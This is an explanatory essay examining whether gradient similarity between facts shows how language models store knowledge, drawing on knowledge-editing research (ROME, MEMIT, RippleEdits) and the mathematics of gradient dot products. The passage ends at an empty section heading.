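# Do gradient similarities reveal how language models store related facts?

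## What would it mean for a model to store two facts together?

A gradient similarity is a number that compares how training on each of two pieces of text would change a language model's weights. To apply it to factual knowledge, researchers take two statements, such as "Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of the United States" and "Leonardo DiCaprio speaks English", work out how the weights would have to shift to make each one more likely, and compare the two shifts. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, read a high similarity as a sign that the model stores the two facts in similar places. Whether they are right depends partly on what "stored in similar places" means, and the phrase has at least three meanings.

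### Facts, weights and layers

A language model takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Researchers in this field treat a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Warsaw, capital of, Poland). They can't look up a triple directly in a model, so they test for it with a query. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) counts a fact as present if the model produces the object in reply to queries that name the subject and the relation. For example, a model passes if it continues "Warsaw is the capital of" with "Poland". The test doesn't show how the model arrived at the answer.

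The model computes its answer from its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. The model keeps a vector, called the hidden state, for each token, and every layer adds two contributions to it. The attention part brings in information from other tokens, so at the end of "Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of" the model can use what it computed at "DiCaprio". The feed-forward part, also called the MLP, works on each token separately. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) writes the sum as h_new = h_old + a + m, where a is the attention output and m is the feed-forward output.

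Most of the debate about stored facts concerns m. The feed-forward part has two weight matrices. The first turns the hidden state into a longer vector k, and the second, W, multiplies k to give the output v = Wk. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed to treat this as a memory, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still presents the idea as one interpretation among others. In the version that people who edit models use, k is a key that encodes the subject and relation, and v is a value from which later layers can produce the object. (The 2020 paper used "key" for weights inside the first matrix, which is a common source of confusion.)

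### Loss, gradient, dot product and cosine

The loss measures how badly a model predicts a given answer. It is usually minus the natural logarithm of the answer's probability, so it is 0.69 if the model gives "Poland" a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if it gives 0.9. The gradient lists how fast the loss changes as each weight increases. If a model had only two weights and its gradient for the Warsaw fact were (3, 4), raising the first weight by 0.01 would raise the loss by about 0.03, and raising the second by the same amount would raise it by about 0.04. To lower the loss, training moves the weights a small step in the direction opposite to the gradient.

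If a second fact has the gradient (4, 3), its dot product with the first gradient, (3, 4), is the sum of the products of matching entries, 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. If the second gradient were ten times as long, the dot product would be 240. The cosine divides the dot product by the product of the two lengths, here 5 × 5, which gives 0.96. It would still be 0.96 with the longer gradient, because it depends only on direction. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, −1 means opposite directions, and 0 means a right angle, as between (3, 4) and (−4, 3).

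### An edit to a person's citizenship

Knowledge editing changes some of a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a chosen query, without retraining. In an example from Qin and colleagues, the edit changes DiCaprio's citizenship from the United States to Syria. ROME, a widely used editing method, computes the key k for the subject at one feed-forward layer, finds a value v* that makes the model answer "Syria", and corrects W so that k retrieves v*. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) gives the correction as (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk). A later method, MEMIT, spreads the correction over several layers and can edit thousands of facts at once.

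Nothing in the edit mentions language or money. But if DiCaprio were Syrian, the currency of his country of citizenship would be the Syrian pound and its official language would be Arabic. His date of birth would stay the same. Cohen and colleagues call the changes that an edit implies its ripple effects, and the term now also covers changes that nobody wants. (Qin and colleagues also use the looser query "Leonardo DiCaprio speaks" and expect "Arabic", although people do not change their language with their passport.)

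Cohen and colleagues turned the idea into six tests. Two of them test composition. In the first, which includes the currency and language questions, the model must combine the edited fact with a fact about the new object, Syria. The second refers to DiCaprio indirectly, for instance by asking for the citizenship of the male lead in *Titanic*. Another test uses an alias of the subject, and another checks logical consequences: if an edit gives Prince a new sibling, the model must also treat Prince as that person's sibling. The last two check that the edit leaves other facts unchanged, including other objects of the same relation (a second citizenship, say) and unrelated facts about the same person.

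Models do poorly on these tests. Editing methods' average scores ranged from 38% to 66% across the models that Cohen and colleagues tried. In a sample of ROME's failures, the model kept the old answer in about a quarter of cases or fewer; otherwise it gave a wrong new answer or something like "unknown". *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five methods on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. On average, the methods made 63% of the wanted changes, but also changed 65% of the facts that should have stayed the same.

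The two follow-up questions can also come apart. On a poster for their paper, Qin and colleagues show an edit that moves the actor Jet Li's citizenship from China to Singapore. Asked about the currency of his country, the edited model answers "Singapore Dollar". Asked about its primary language, it still answers "Chinese", where the poster expects "English". One might say that the model stored currency together with citizenship and language apart from it. (It may also matter that "Singapore Dollar" begins with the very word that the edit made more likely.)

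### Three meanings of shared storage

"The model stores these two facts together" can mean any of the following:

- Same weights: both answers depend on the same weights.
- Joint change: training the model on one fact changes its answer about the other.
- Common information: both answers draw on one stored item. The model would get from DiCaprio to the dollar by way of the United States, using the same stored link that answers the citizenship query.

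These meanings are not fully independent. Training can change an answer only by changing some weight the answer depends on, and two answers that use the same stored item both depend on the weights that hold it. So joint change and common information each imply some shared weights. Shared weights don't imply joint change or common information, and neither of those implies the other.

Two facts can use all the same weights and still be edited independently. Suppose a weight matrix W has the rows (4, −2) and (3, 1). The key (1, 1), for DiCaprio's citizenship, retrieves the value (2, 4), and the key (1, −1), for Warsaw's country, retrieves (6, 2). Both answers depend on all four weights. If we use ROME's formula to change DiCaprio's value to (4, 0), the rows become (5, −1) and (1, −1). Every weight has changed, but Warsaw's key still retrieves (6, 2), because the two keys are orthogonal and a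 correction along one has no effect along the other.

Real matrices have room for many such directions. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved that a single matrix can hold a set of unrelated associations as a sum of products, one for each key and its answer, and that the number it can hold grows almost in proportion to the number of weights. The keys need not be exactly at right angles. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, used cities and their countries to illustrate the limit for random vectors, which is that p associations fit into a d-by-d matrix as long as p log p stays below d²/2. That is roughly 46,000 associations for a matrix with a million weights, although the formula is exact only for very large matrices. If facts are packed this densely, practically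 any two facts in a layer share weights, so saying that a particular pair does is hardly informative.

AlphaEdit deliberately uses this room. Fang and colleagues collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and allow edits to W only in directions where those keys have almost no component. In theory this prevents any change to the protected facts, but because the directions are only approximately free, *BetaEdit* (2026) found that protected knowledge was disturbed more as the number of edits grew. Suresh and Hariharan found that performance was stable through 3,000 edits and declined after about 5,000. Separating facts inside shared weights is therefore possible in real models, within limits.

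Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) give the best example of facts changing together without sharing information, in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*. They trained models on single odd texts, one of which links the feeling of joy with the colour vermilion. Afterwards a model also gave vermilion as a possible colour of sand, polluted water and human skin, although no stored item connects joy to sand. The effect was strong mainly when the model had given the key word a probability below about one in a thousand before training, so it depended on how surprising the text was. Leaving out the largest weight updates reduced the spread while the model still learned the text.

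Two facts can draw on common information without changing together, because recall has stages. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) distinguish lookup layers, which add an athlete's sport to the hidden state at the athlete's name, from components that later extract the sport and turn it into an answer. They edited athletes' sports in three models, then tested the edits with multiple-choice questions. Edits to the lookup layers carried over to the new format better than edits placed by causal tracing, a method that finds influential components by their effect on the output. Their explanation is that an edit to the extraction stage can change one kind of answer while leaving the old sport in the hidden state, where it can still be used to answer another kind of question. The experiment tested one fact in two formats, but the same thing could happen with two facts, such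 as citizenship and currency.

It is also doubtful that the currency answer uses the citizenship fact. A model might have learned to associate "DiCaprio" with "dollar" from texts that mention both. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models answering without written reasoning failed completely to combine two invented facts learned from separate fine-tuning documents, but had some success when both facts appeared in the same document. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models could barely answer two-step questions about birth years without written reasoning, even in the largest runs, which used 8 billion weights and a trillion training tokens. Most editing experiments use models with no more weights than that, such as GPT-J.

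A model may store what a person would count as one fact in more than one place. *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) attributes failures to transfer knowledge between languages to separate, language-specific representations of the same fact. *CLM-Bench* (2026) shows that one can edit the same fact to different values in Chinese and in English, and that the update directions for the two edits have almost nothing in common.

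### From similar gradients to shared storage

The inference from gradients to storage has three steps:

1. The gradient of a fact shows which weights matter for that fact.
2. Two facts with similar gradients therefore depend on similar weights.
3. Facts that depend on similar weights are stored together.

Qin and colleagues use gradients to represent where a model stores a fact, because gradients indicate which weights raise or lower the probability of its answer. On their poster, they label the gradient "parameters responsible for storing" the fact. Their measure, GradSim, is the cosine between the gradients of two facts' answer probabilities. They found that it correlates with ripple effects, but acknowledge that a correlation does not establish the cause. Huang and colleagues use nearly the same cosine only as a proxy for which facts tend to change together, which doesn't require any assumption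 about where the facts are stored.

Causal tracing and comparisons of gradients from different layers both bear on the first step. Causal tracing intervenes on parts of a model to find which ones matter, and its results may or may not agree with the gradients. The evidence relevant to the second step is both mathematical and experimental. It includes how a layer's gradient breaks down into a key and an error signal, whether pairs that share wording but not meaning score high, and how the ranking changes when one changes the normalisation or accounts for the curvature of the loss (how steeply it rises in each direction). The third step requires experiments in which researchers edit, fine-tune or retrain a model and record which other answers change. Hidden-state similarity also matters here because it might predict the same changes without any gradients.

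### Why the distinction matters in practice

People who edit models want to know the side effects in advance. In *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) give an example in which editing a political fact changes a model's answer about an unrelated musical one. They assembled 11,427 facts to map such connections before anyone makes an edit. A score that reliably predicts which facts will change together would be enough for this, even if it revealed nothing about how the model stores them.

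Removing knowledge is more demanding, because a developer who wants a model to lose a dangerous fact has to change the stored information behind the various answers that use it. Otherwise, the model may still give the fact in answer to a different question. Guo and colleagues tested for this by retraining their edited models on half of the altered facts and checking whether the original answers to the other half came back. Models edited in the lookup layers relearned the original answers less than models edited in other ways. A high gradient similarity between two queries would help a developer only if it indicated that the model uses the same stored information to answer both.

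A third use is to trace an answer back to training text. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) shows that any linear layer trained by gradient descent can be rewritten as a function of its training examples, so in principle each example's contribution to an output can be identified. For whole models, influence functions estimate how a prediction would change if a given training example were missing. If a model wrongly claims that DiCaprio is Syrian, an auditor would want to find the documents that caused the claim. A document whose gradient resembles that of the answer is a natural candidate, but it might only be another text about Syria.

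## What does a gradient similarity actually measure?

The dot product of two facts' gradients estimates how much a small training step on one fact would change the loss on the other. This estimate requires no assumption about where or how the model stores facts.

### One small training step

Let g_x and g_y be the gradients of the loss on two facts, x and y. Plain gradient descent on x changes the weights by −η g_x, where η, the step size, is a small number. When the weights move a little, the loss on y changes by roughly the slope in each weight times the distance that weight moves, added up over all weights. That sum is the dot product of g_y with the change in the weights, so

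change in loss on y ≈ −η (g_x · g_y).

With the earlier gradients, (3, 4) for x and (4, 3) for y, and a step size of 0.001, a step on x lowers the two weights by 0.003 and 0.004. The loss on y then falls by 4 × 0.003 + 3 × 0.004 = 0.024, which is the step size times the dot product, 0.001 × 24. If the dot product is negative, the loss on y rises. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the same rule for the sign.

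The formula leaves out terms that grow with the square of the step size, so it is exact only in the limit of very small steps. It still works well at the step sizes people use in training. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports a correlation of 0.978 between the formula's estimates and the actual change in loss at each step of training a small network to recognise handwritten digits. For GPT-2, an early language model, *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) reports a relative error generally below 10%.

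GradSim uses the gradients of the answers' probabilities instead of their losses, but for a cosine this makes no difference. The gradient of log P is the gradient of P divided by P, and since P is positive, the two point the same way. The loss is −log P, which reverses both facts' gradients and leaves the angle between them as it was. (A dot product does change. If the two answers have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001, the dot product of the log-probability gradients is about 1,100 times that of the probability gradients.)

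Dividing by the lengths matters more, because it removes the size of the effect. Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021), in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, consider a step just large enough to change x by a fixed amount. The step changes y by that amount times (g_x · g_y) / |g_x|². If g_x is (3, 4) and g_y is (40, 30), lowering the loss on x by 0.01 lowers the loss on y by 0.096, but lowering the loss on y by 0.01 lowers the loss on x by only about 0.001. The cosine is 0.96 in both directions, so it can be high even when one effect is much larger than the other.

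The choice of optimiser is a more serious limitation. Developers mostly train language models with Adam or a variant of it rather than plain gradient descent, and Adam gives each weight its own step size based on past gradients. The gradients (3, 4) and (−4, 3) have a dot product of zero, but if Adam moves the first weight twice as far as plain descent would, the sum becomes 2 × 3 × (−4) + 4 × 3 = −12, and training on one fact harms the other. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of about 0.11 between scores built from plain gradient products and training examples' true contributions under Adam, although it gives 0.74 for another comparison. The plain version may still be good enough for some purposes. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier test in which models trained on data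 selected by gradient scores averaged 49.7 with the plain version and 50.5 with the Adam version, compared with 46.0 for random selection.

ROME edits a model without taking a gradient step, and it usually makes a large change to one matrix. The formula gives some reason to expect gradient similarity to correlate with ripple effects, but doesn't guarantee it. The dot product and the cosine also ignore curvature. Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, describe both as approximations to influence functions that leave out the inverse Hessian.

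### Outputs, losses and the neural tangent kernel

Gradient dot products also appear in a well-known theory of how neural networks learn. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) defines a kernel as the dot product of the gradients of a network's output, rather than its loss, for two inputs. A language model outputs a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, so for any two queries the kernel is a matrix with an entry for every pair of tokens. Multiplying this matrix on each side by the model's prediction error for the corresponding query gives the dot product of the two loss gradients. A gradient similarity between two facts therefore depends on both how the network connects the two queries and how wrong it currently is about each answer.

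Jacot and colleagues proved that the kernel stays constant during training if the network is infinitely wide. In a real network, the kernel changes as the weights change, so a similarity measured before training may not hold at the end. This change may be tolerable. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) cites evidence that the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly stable while a language model is fine-tuned.

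Charpiat and colleagues arrived at the kernel after training a network to align maps with satellite images. The network became more accurate than the maps it had learned from, apparently because errors averaged out over similar images. To determine which images were similar for the network, they asked how much changing its output for one image would change its output for another. They also proved a result that supports the storage reading in an extreme case. If a network uses each weight only once per input, and two inputs have identical output gradients, then every internal activity that affects the output is the same for both.

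However, the theorem doesn't cover transformers, because they apply the same weights to every token. In networks that reuse weights, identical gradients only require sums of activities to match. The theorem also applies only to identical gradients, not to those with a cosine of, say, 0.6. Charpiat and colleagues avoided loss gradients because these depend on the training objective and on label errors as well as on the network. GradSim has the same problem because it compares gradients of an answer's probability, which point along the loss gradients.

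### Keys and error signals

For a single weight matrix and a single token, one can write down exactly what goes into the score. Recall that a feed-forward layer computes v = Wk, where k is the key. Let δ be the error signal, the gradient of the loss with respect to v. Raising the weight in row i and column j by a small amount raises the i-th entry of v by that amount times the j-th entry of k, so the slope of the loss in this weight is δ_i k_j. The whole gradient is the matrix δkᵀ. If we multiply two such matrices entry by entry and add up the results, the sum splits into two factors:

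g_x · g_y = (δ_x · δ_y)(k_x · k_y).

The length of δkᵀ is the length of δ times the length of k, so the cosine of the gradients is the cosine of the keys times the cosine of the error signals. Garima and colleagues derived the dot-product version to save computing time, and Ding and colleagues and *AlphaToken* (2026) use it for the same reason. Because the score also depends on the error signals, it can reveal little about the keys alone.

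Suppose the key for the Warsaw fact is (1, 0) and the key for the DiCaprio fact is (0.8, 0.6). Both have length 1, and their cosine is 0.8.

| Error signal, Warsaw | Error signal, DiCaprio | Cosine of keys | Cosine of error signals | Cosine of gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 0.8 | −1 | −0.8 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

The keys are the same in every row of the table, so the model looks up the two facts in equally similar ways, yet the score ranges from 0.8 to −0.8. In the table's last row, the Warsaw gradient is zero outside the first row of W and the DiCaprio gradient is zero outside the second, so the score is 0. The facts still interfere, because a step on Warsaw changes what W returns for DiCaprio's key by 0.8 times as much as it changes the output for Warsaw's key. That change lies in a direction that doesn't affect the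 probability of the answer we scored, but it could well affect the probability of another answer.

A study of fine-tuning suggests that key overlap can reduce a model's accuracy on facts it already knew, whatever the new answers are. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) taught a model with 1.5 billion weights a million invented facts about which country a place is in. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Accuracy on facts the model already knew fell by 38 to 41 percentage points with the name-like places and by about 4 with the identifiers. It made almost no difference whether the answers were real countries, invented countries or random labels. These drops accumulated over a million facts and many steps, so they don't contradict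 the formula for one step, but they are a reason to look at the keys separately.

For two facts about the same person, the keys may not help at all. In GPT-style models, the hidden state at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. The queries "Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of" and "Leonardo DiCaprio speaks" start with the same words, so they have identical keys at "DiCaprio" in every layer. The same is true of a query about his date of birth, if it begins with his name. At that token the cosine of the gradients is just the cosine of the error signals: it measures whether the two answers would become more likely through the same change to what the layer returns for DiCaprio. (If the query is "The name of the currency in the country of citizenship of Leonardo DiCaprio is", the keys do differ, because other words come first.)

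### How the answer enters the score

The error signal starts at the model's output, where it has one value for each token in the vocabulary: the derivative of the loss with respect to that token's logit. This equals the probability the model gives the token, minus 1 if the token is the right answer. A model with a vocabulary of only "Poland", "France" and "Syria" might give them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 on two different queries. If the right answer to both is "Poland", both error signals are (−0.5, 0.25, 0.25), and their cosine is 1. If the right answer to one of them is "France" instead, its error signal becomes (0.5, −0.75, 0.25) and the cosine drops to about −0.65, even though the queries and the stored facts have not changed.

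A shared answer word can therefore raise the score by itself. Qin and colleagues observed a pattern consistent with this when they studied edits that cause a model to give the new answer to every related question. When the question was what language DiCaprio speaks, the edited answer "Syria" had a much higher GradSim than the correct answer, "Arabic". Both cases use the same question, so the keys are identical up to the end of it. The difference must come from the error signals, or from later tokens if an answer is longer than one token.

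The answers don't have to be identical to have this effect. The error at the output passes back through the readout, the matrix that turns the last hidden state into logits, so tokens with similar rows in that matrix produce similar error signals in earlier layers. Ren and colleagues tested this by matching English exam questions with translations into four languages, using an approximate score calculated from hidden states and predictions. The score found the right match 49% of the time when it counted only direct overlap between output tokens, and 63% of the time when they added the part that passes through the readout.

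### Several tokens and several layers

A query has more than one token, and W acts on each of them. The gradient for the whole text is the sum of one product δkᵀ per token, so the dot product of two texts' gradients is a sum over all pairs of tokens, one from each text:

g_x · g_y = Σ_s Σ_t (δ_x,s · δ_y,t)(k_x,s · k_y,t).

Two seven-token queries have 49 token pairs, most of which don't involve either subject. The cosine also no longer splits into a key part and an error part.

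Suppose two queries each consist of a subject and the word "of". The subjects have orthogonal keys, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and "of" has the key (0, 0, 1) in both queries. If all four error signals are the same vector of length 1, the dot product of the gradients is 1 and each gradient has a length of √2, so the cosine is 0.5, entirely because of the shared word "of". Contributions from different pairs of tokens can also cancel, so two facts with closely matching subject keys can score near zero.

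The contributions of different layers also add up, and their signs are hard to predict. Ren and colleagues' approximation assumes that the error signal from the output reaches every layer unchanged. In a model with 24 layers, the approximation ranked the sizes of the true gradient products fairly well (a rank correlation of about 0.7), but it got their signs right no more often than chance. After the model was fine-tuned for 100 steps on similar data, the approximation got nearly 70% of the signs right. Ren and colleagues don't know why so little training helps so much. At least in the untuned model, the hidden states and answers of two facts aren't enough to predict whether the facts help or harm each other.

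### Facts the model already knows

Gradients are least informative about the facts a model has learned best. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and the right one's logit is 3 higher than the other's. The model then gives the right answer a probability of 0.953, and the slope of the loss with respect to that logit difference is −0.047. If further training strengthens the association until the difference is 6, the probability rises to 0.9975, but the slope shrinks to −0.0025, which makes the gradient about 19 times shorter.

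Kaplan and colleagues give the same result for a memory matrix that stores each fact as a product u kᵀ of an answer direction and a key. A training step on the fact adds η(u − ū)kᵀ, where ū is the average of all answer directions, weighted by the model's probabilities for them. As the right answer's probability approaches 1, ū approaches u and the update approaches zero, but u kᵀ remains in the matrix. Gradients are long when the model is confidently wrong. A formula from Ren and colleagues implies that the error signal at the output is 100 times longer when the model gives all its probability to one wrong answer than when it gives 99% to the right answer and 1% to a wrong one.

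The cosine removes these differences in length, but the directions it compares may not mean much. Suppose a model answers "Poland" with 99% probability to questions about both Warsaw and Kraków. The output error signals, whose cosine is one factor of the score, have a cosine of 1 if the remaining 1% goes to "Germany" in both cases, but only 0.5 if it goes to "Germany" in one and "Russia" in the other. Charpiat and colleagues point out that if the training labels contain errors, the loss gradients at the end of training point in random directions, and Garima and colleagues warn that scores from the final model alone can be noisy. Qin and colleagues mainly used facts about popular subjects, so that the models would be likely to know them. This is sensible for testing edits, but it probably means that some of their gradients come from facts the models already predicted with little error.

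A gradient shows where a change would alter an answer, which need not be where the model stores it. For example, the weights in a transformer's normalisation layers only scale the hidden state up or down. They have a nonzero gradient for practically every fact, but they store no particular fact. One can also compute a gradient for a claim the model hasn't learned. "Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of Syria" has a gradient, probably a large one, even before the model is edited. That gradient can't identify the "parameters responsible for storing" the claim, because the model doesn't store it yet.

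### What follows for shared storage

The dot product of two facts' gradients directly estimates how training on one fact affects the other. If it is positive, a step that makes one answer more likely also makes the other more likely; if it is negative, the other becomes less likely. The estimate holds for the particular answers scored and for small, plain gradient steps. The cosine has the same sign as the dot product but doesn't measure the size of the change.

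Gradient similarity is less closely related to whether two facts share weights. If the dot product isn't zero, at least one weight affects both answers, but this is true of practically any two facts in a dense model. A dot product of zero doesn't show that the facts use separate weights. For example, the gradients (3, 4) and (−4, 3) are orthogonal, although both facts depend on both weights.

Gradient similarity does not reliably measure shared information. The score can be zero for two answers that draw on the same stored item if their error signals are orthogonal. Unrelated facts can also score high because they share an answer word or a few ordinary tokens.

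## Does gradient similarity predict which facts change together?

Among answers that should change with an edit, gradient similarity predicts fairly well which ones do. For answers that should stay the same, the evidence is weaker and partly contradictory. Much of the debate goes back to a short paper by Qin and colleagues, who expected facts that depend on similar weights to respond similarly when an edit changes those weights.

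### The original experiment

Qin and colleagues took their edits from RippleEdits, the benchmark that Cohen and colleagues built around their six tests of ripple effects. Its facts come from Wikidata, a public database, and cover 54 relations. The main experiment uses the "popular" part, which has 1,000 edits to facts about subjects with heavily visited Wikipedia pages. These edits are deliberately false, because Cohen and colleagues drew the new objects at random from objects of the same relation. For example, one edit changes Bill Gates's wife to Ricciarda Cybo Malaspina. Another experiment uses the "recent" part, which contains real facts from Wikidata entries that changed after July 2022.

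The models were LLaMA-2, with 7 billion weights, which Qin and colleagues edited with ROME and MEMIT, and the smaller GPT-2 XL, for which they report only ROME. In symbols, the cosine they compute for an edited fact x and a related fact y is

GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(a_x | q_x), ∇P(a_y | q_y)),

where q is the query, a is the answer and ∇P is the gradient of the answer's probability. They measured in three ways how well the edit carried over to y:

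- Absolute gain is the rise in the log-probability of the correct new answer. If "Arabic" goes from a probability of 0.001 to 0.1, the gain is 4.6.
- Relative gain is the absolute gain for y divided by the gain for the edited answer itself. If "Syria" gained 9.2, the relative gain for "Arabic" is 0.5.
- Exact match is the share of 50 randomly sampled answers, each at most 15 tokens long, that contain the correct new answer.

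Each cell in the table below gives the Pearson correlation with GradSim, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, followed by the Spearman correlation, which compares only their rank order.

| Model, method, part of RippleEdits | Absolute gain | Relative gain | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, ROME, popular | 0.80 / 0.81 | 0.85 / 0.81 | 0.81 / 0.75 |
| LLaMA-2, MEMIT, popular | 0.77 / 0.60 | 0.11 / 0.58 | 0.73 / 0.55 |
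| GPT-2 XL, ROME, popular | 0.63 / 0.71 | 0.01 / 0.64 | 0.82 / 0.69 |
| LLaMA-2, ROME, recent | 0.50 / 0.45 | 0.10 / 0.46 | 0.63 / 0.50 |

Qin and colleagues highlight a correlation of 0.85 for relative gain, the highest of the twelve Pearson correlations. The other three for relative gain are close to zero, probably because relative gain is calculated by division. If an edit barely raises the probability of its own answer, the denominator is tiny and the quotient can be enormous. A few such outliers can greatly distort a Pearson correlation, but they hardly affect a Spearman correlation, and the Spearman values for relative gain are between 0.46 and 0.81. Overall, the table shows a moderate to strong association with both models and both editing methods.

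The same GradSim value can correspond to very different amounts of change. As GradSim goes from 0 to 1, the fitted line rises by about 28 units of log-probability for LLaMA-2 edited with ROME, but by only about 3 for GPT-2 XL. A difference like this is to be expected because GradSim is a cosine, which ignores the lengths of the gradients.

### Two clusters of points

Qin and colleagues observe that the points in their plots form two clusters, and suggest that one contains successful edits and the other failed ones. Two such clusters can produce a high overall correlation even if GradSim is unrelated to the outcome within each cluster. For example, if the clusters are equally large and their centres are four within-cluster standard deviations apart on both axes, the overall Pearson correlation would be 0.8.

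Failed edits would explain why one cluster lies lower than the other, but not why it also has lower GradSim values, which it must have for the clusters to produce the correlation. This may be because the benchmark mixes different types of question. If a question uses an alias for DiCaprio, or describes him as the male lead in *Titanic*, the correct answer is the edited object itself, "Syria". If it asks about his country's currency, the correct answer is something else. Two queries with the same answer tend to have similar gradients for that reason alone, whether that answer is the old one, "United States", or the new one. Edited models also do well on aliases, with an accuracy of at least 86.8% in every setting that Cohen and colleagues tried.

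Based on Cohen and colleagues' question counts, the edited object is the correct answer to about half of the relevant questions in the popular part and a third in the recent part. The correlations are weaker in the recent part, which fits this explanation, although the two parts also differ in other ways. In an appendix, Qin and colleagues repeat their plots with each point marked by question type, and they consider the pattern consistent across types. However, they don't report a separate correlation for each type, which would be more useful here.

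Leaving out the failed edits would also help. Cohen and colleagues did this in their evaluation, and also dropped questions that the model couldn't answer before the edit. On average, 784 of the 1,000 popular edits remained for the first version of LLaMA. Correlations for those edits alone would show whether GradSim predicts which answers follow a successful edit.

### Negation, repeated answers and translation

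Qin and colleagues examine three kinds of failure after an edit. They write in the abstract, in both the earlier version and the published conference version, that these failures often coincide with very low GradSim, but this is true of one kind and false of another.

Editing a fact can also wrongly change the model's answer to its negation. After an edit that makes DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, both LLaMA-2 and GPT-2 XL also complete "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gain in log-probability for the negated sentence is nearly a linear function of the gain for the original: 0.80 times that gain, plus 3.6. A gain of 20 for the original sentence therefore corresponds to a gain of about 19.6 for the negated one. The gradient similarity (GradSim) between original and negated facts is "very high", and Qin and colleagues conclude that the model stores the two in similar locations.

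To test whether edits transfer between languages, Qin and colleagues edited Baichuan, a model trained on Chinese and English, in one language and questioned it in the other. The model mostly failed to give the new answer, and the GradSim values between the Chinese and English versions of a fact were mostly near zero.

In the remaining case, the edited model repeats "Syria" when asked what language DiCaprio speaks. That answer had a much higher gradient similarity than "Arabic", so high similarity again accompanied an unwanted change.

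GradSim successfully predicted joint change in all three results. The answers with high scores changed along with the edit, and those with low scores mostly didn't. Whether the outcome counts as a failure depends on what people wanted the model to do, which GradSim doesn't measure. The abstract summarizes the findings poorly, but the findings agree with the main correlation.

For the claim that similar gradients reveal common information, negation is the more damaging case. Low similarity between languages is easy to reconcile with it. The model might keep two separate records of DiCaprio's citizenship, so that an edit changes one and leaves the other alone. (The low score doesn't prove this. "Syria" and its Chinese translation are different tokens, so their error signals could be nearly orthogonal even if both answers came from one record.)

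High similarity between a claim and its denial is harder to explain. If the model answered the negated query by looking up DiCaprio's citizenship and then avoiding that country, strengthening the stored link to Syria would make "Syria" less likely after "is not a citizen of", making the cosine negative. The measured cosines are high and positive, so the model isn't using the citizenship fact as the sentence requires.

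GradSim is high here for two statements that can't both be true, so a developer can't take a high score to mean that the model connects two facts in a way that will keep them consistent after an edit. The model may look up the same record for both queries regardless of the word "not", in which case the high score would correctly reflect that lookup. But the queries also share nearly all their words, and their answer if one scores "Syria" in both. This overlap could produce a high score with or without a common record.

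### Old answers or new ones?

It is unclear whether the correlations were computed with the original answers or the edited ones. The paper's formula uses the original answers, such as "United States" and "English", but the diagram on its first page uses the edited ones, "Syria" and "Arabic". The analysis of repeated answers also uses the edited ones. On their poster, Qin and colleagues write the score with the edited facts and specify that the gradients come from the model before the edit.

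If they used the new answers, the correlation is less surprising, because the score then estimates the same quantity they measured, apart from the size and form of the edit. The correlation is still useful because it shows that the approximation holds for an edit as large as ROME's. However, the gradient of an answer the model hasn't learned isn't evidence about how the model stores facts.

If they used the old answers, the score compares facts that the model probably stores. But the prediction then also depends on the correct new answers becoming more likely as the old ones weaken. An edit could weaken "United States" and "English" together without making "Arabic" any more likely, and the model might end up answering "French". This is a realistic possibility, because Cohen and colleagues found that edited models often fail by giving a wrong new answer.

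The paper's most direct argument that gradients show where a fact is stored also relies on a new answer. Qin and colleagues expressed one claim, that DiCaprio's currency is the Syrian pound, in three ways: a long statement about the currency of his country of citizenship, a short statement about the currency he uses, and a question. For each wording, they summed the absolute gradient values in the second feed-forward matrix of each of LLaMA's 32 layers. The three profiles looked very similar, which they take as a sign that specific weights may encode a piece of knowledge.

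The claim is false, and the model had presumably never learned it. There is also no comparison with an unrelated fact, such as the capital of Poland, which would have shown whether the profile's shape depends on the fact. Gradients might be larger in some layers than in others for almost any text. Even a match specific to the fact would be weak evidence about individual weights, because the profile reduces each layer to a single number. For example, the gradients (3, 4) and (−4, 3) are at right angles, but the absolute values in each add up to 7.

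### Answers that should stay the same

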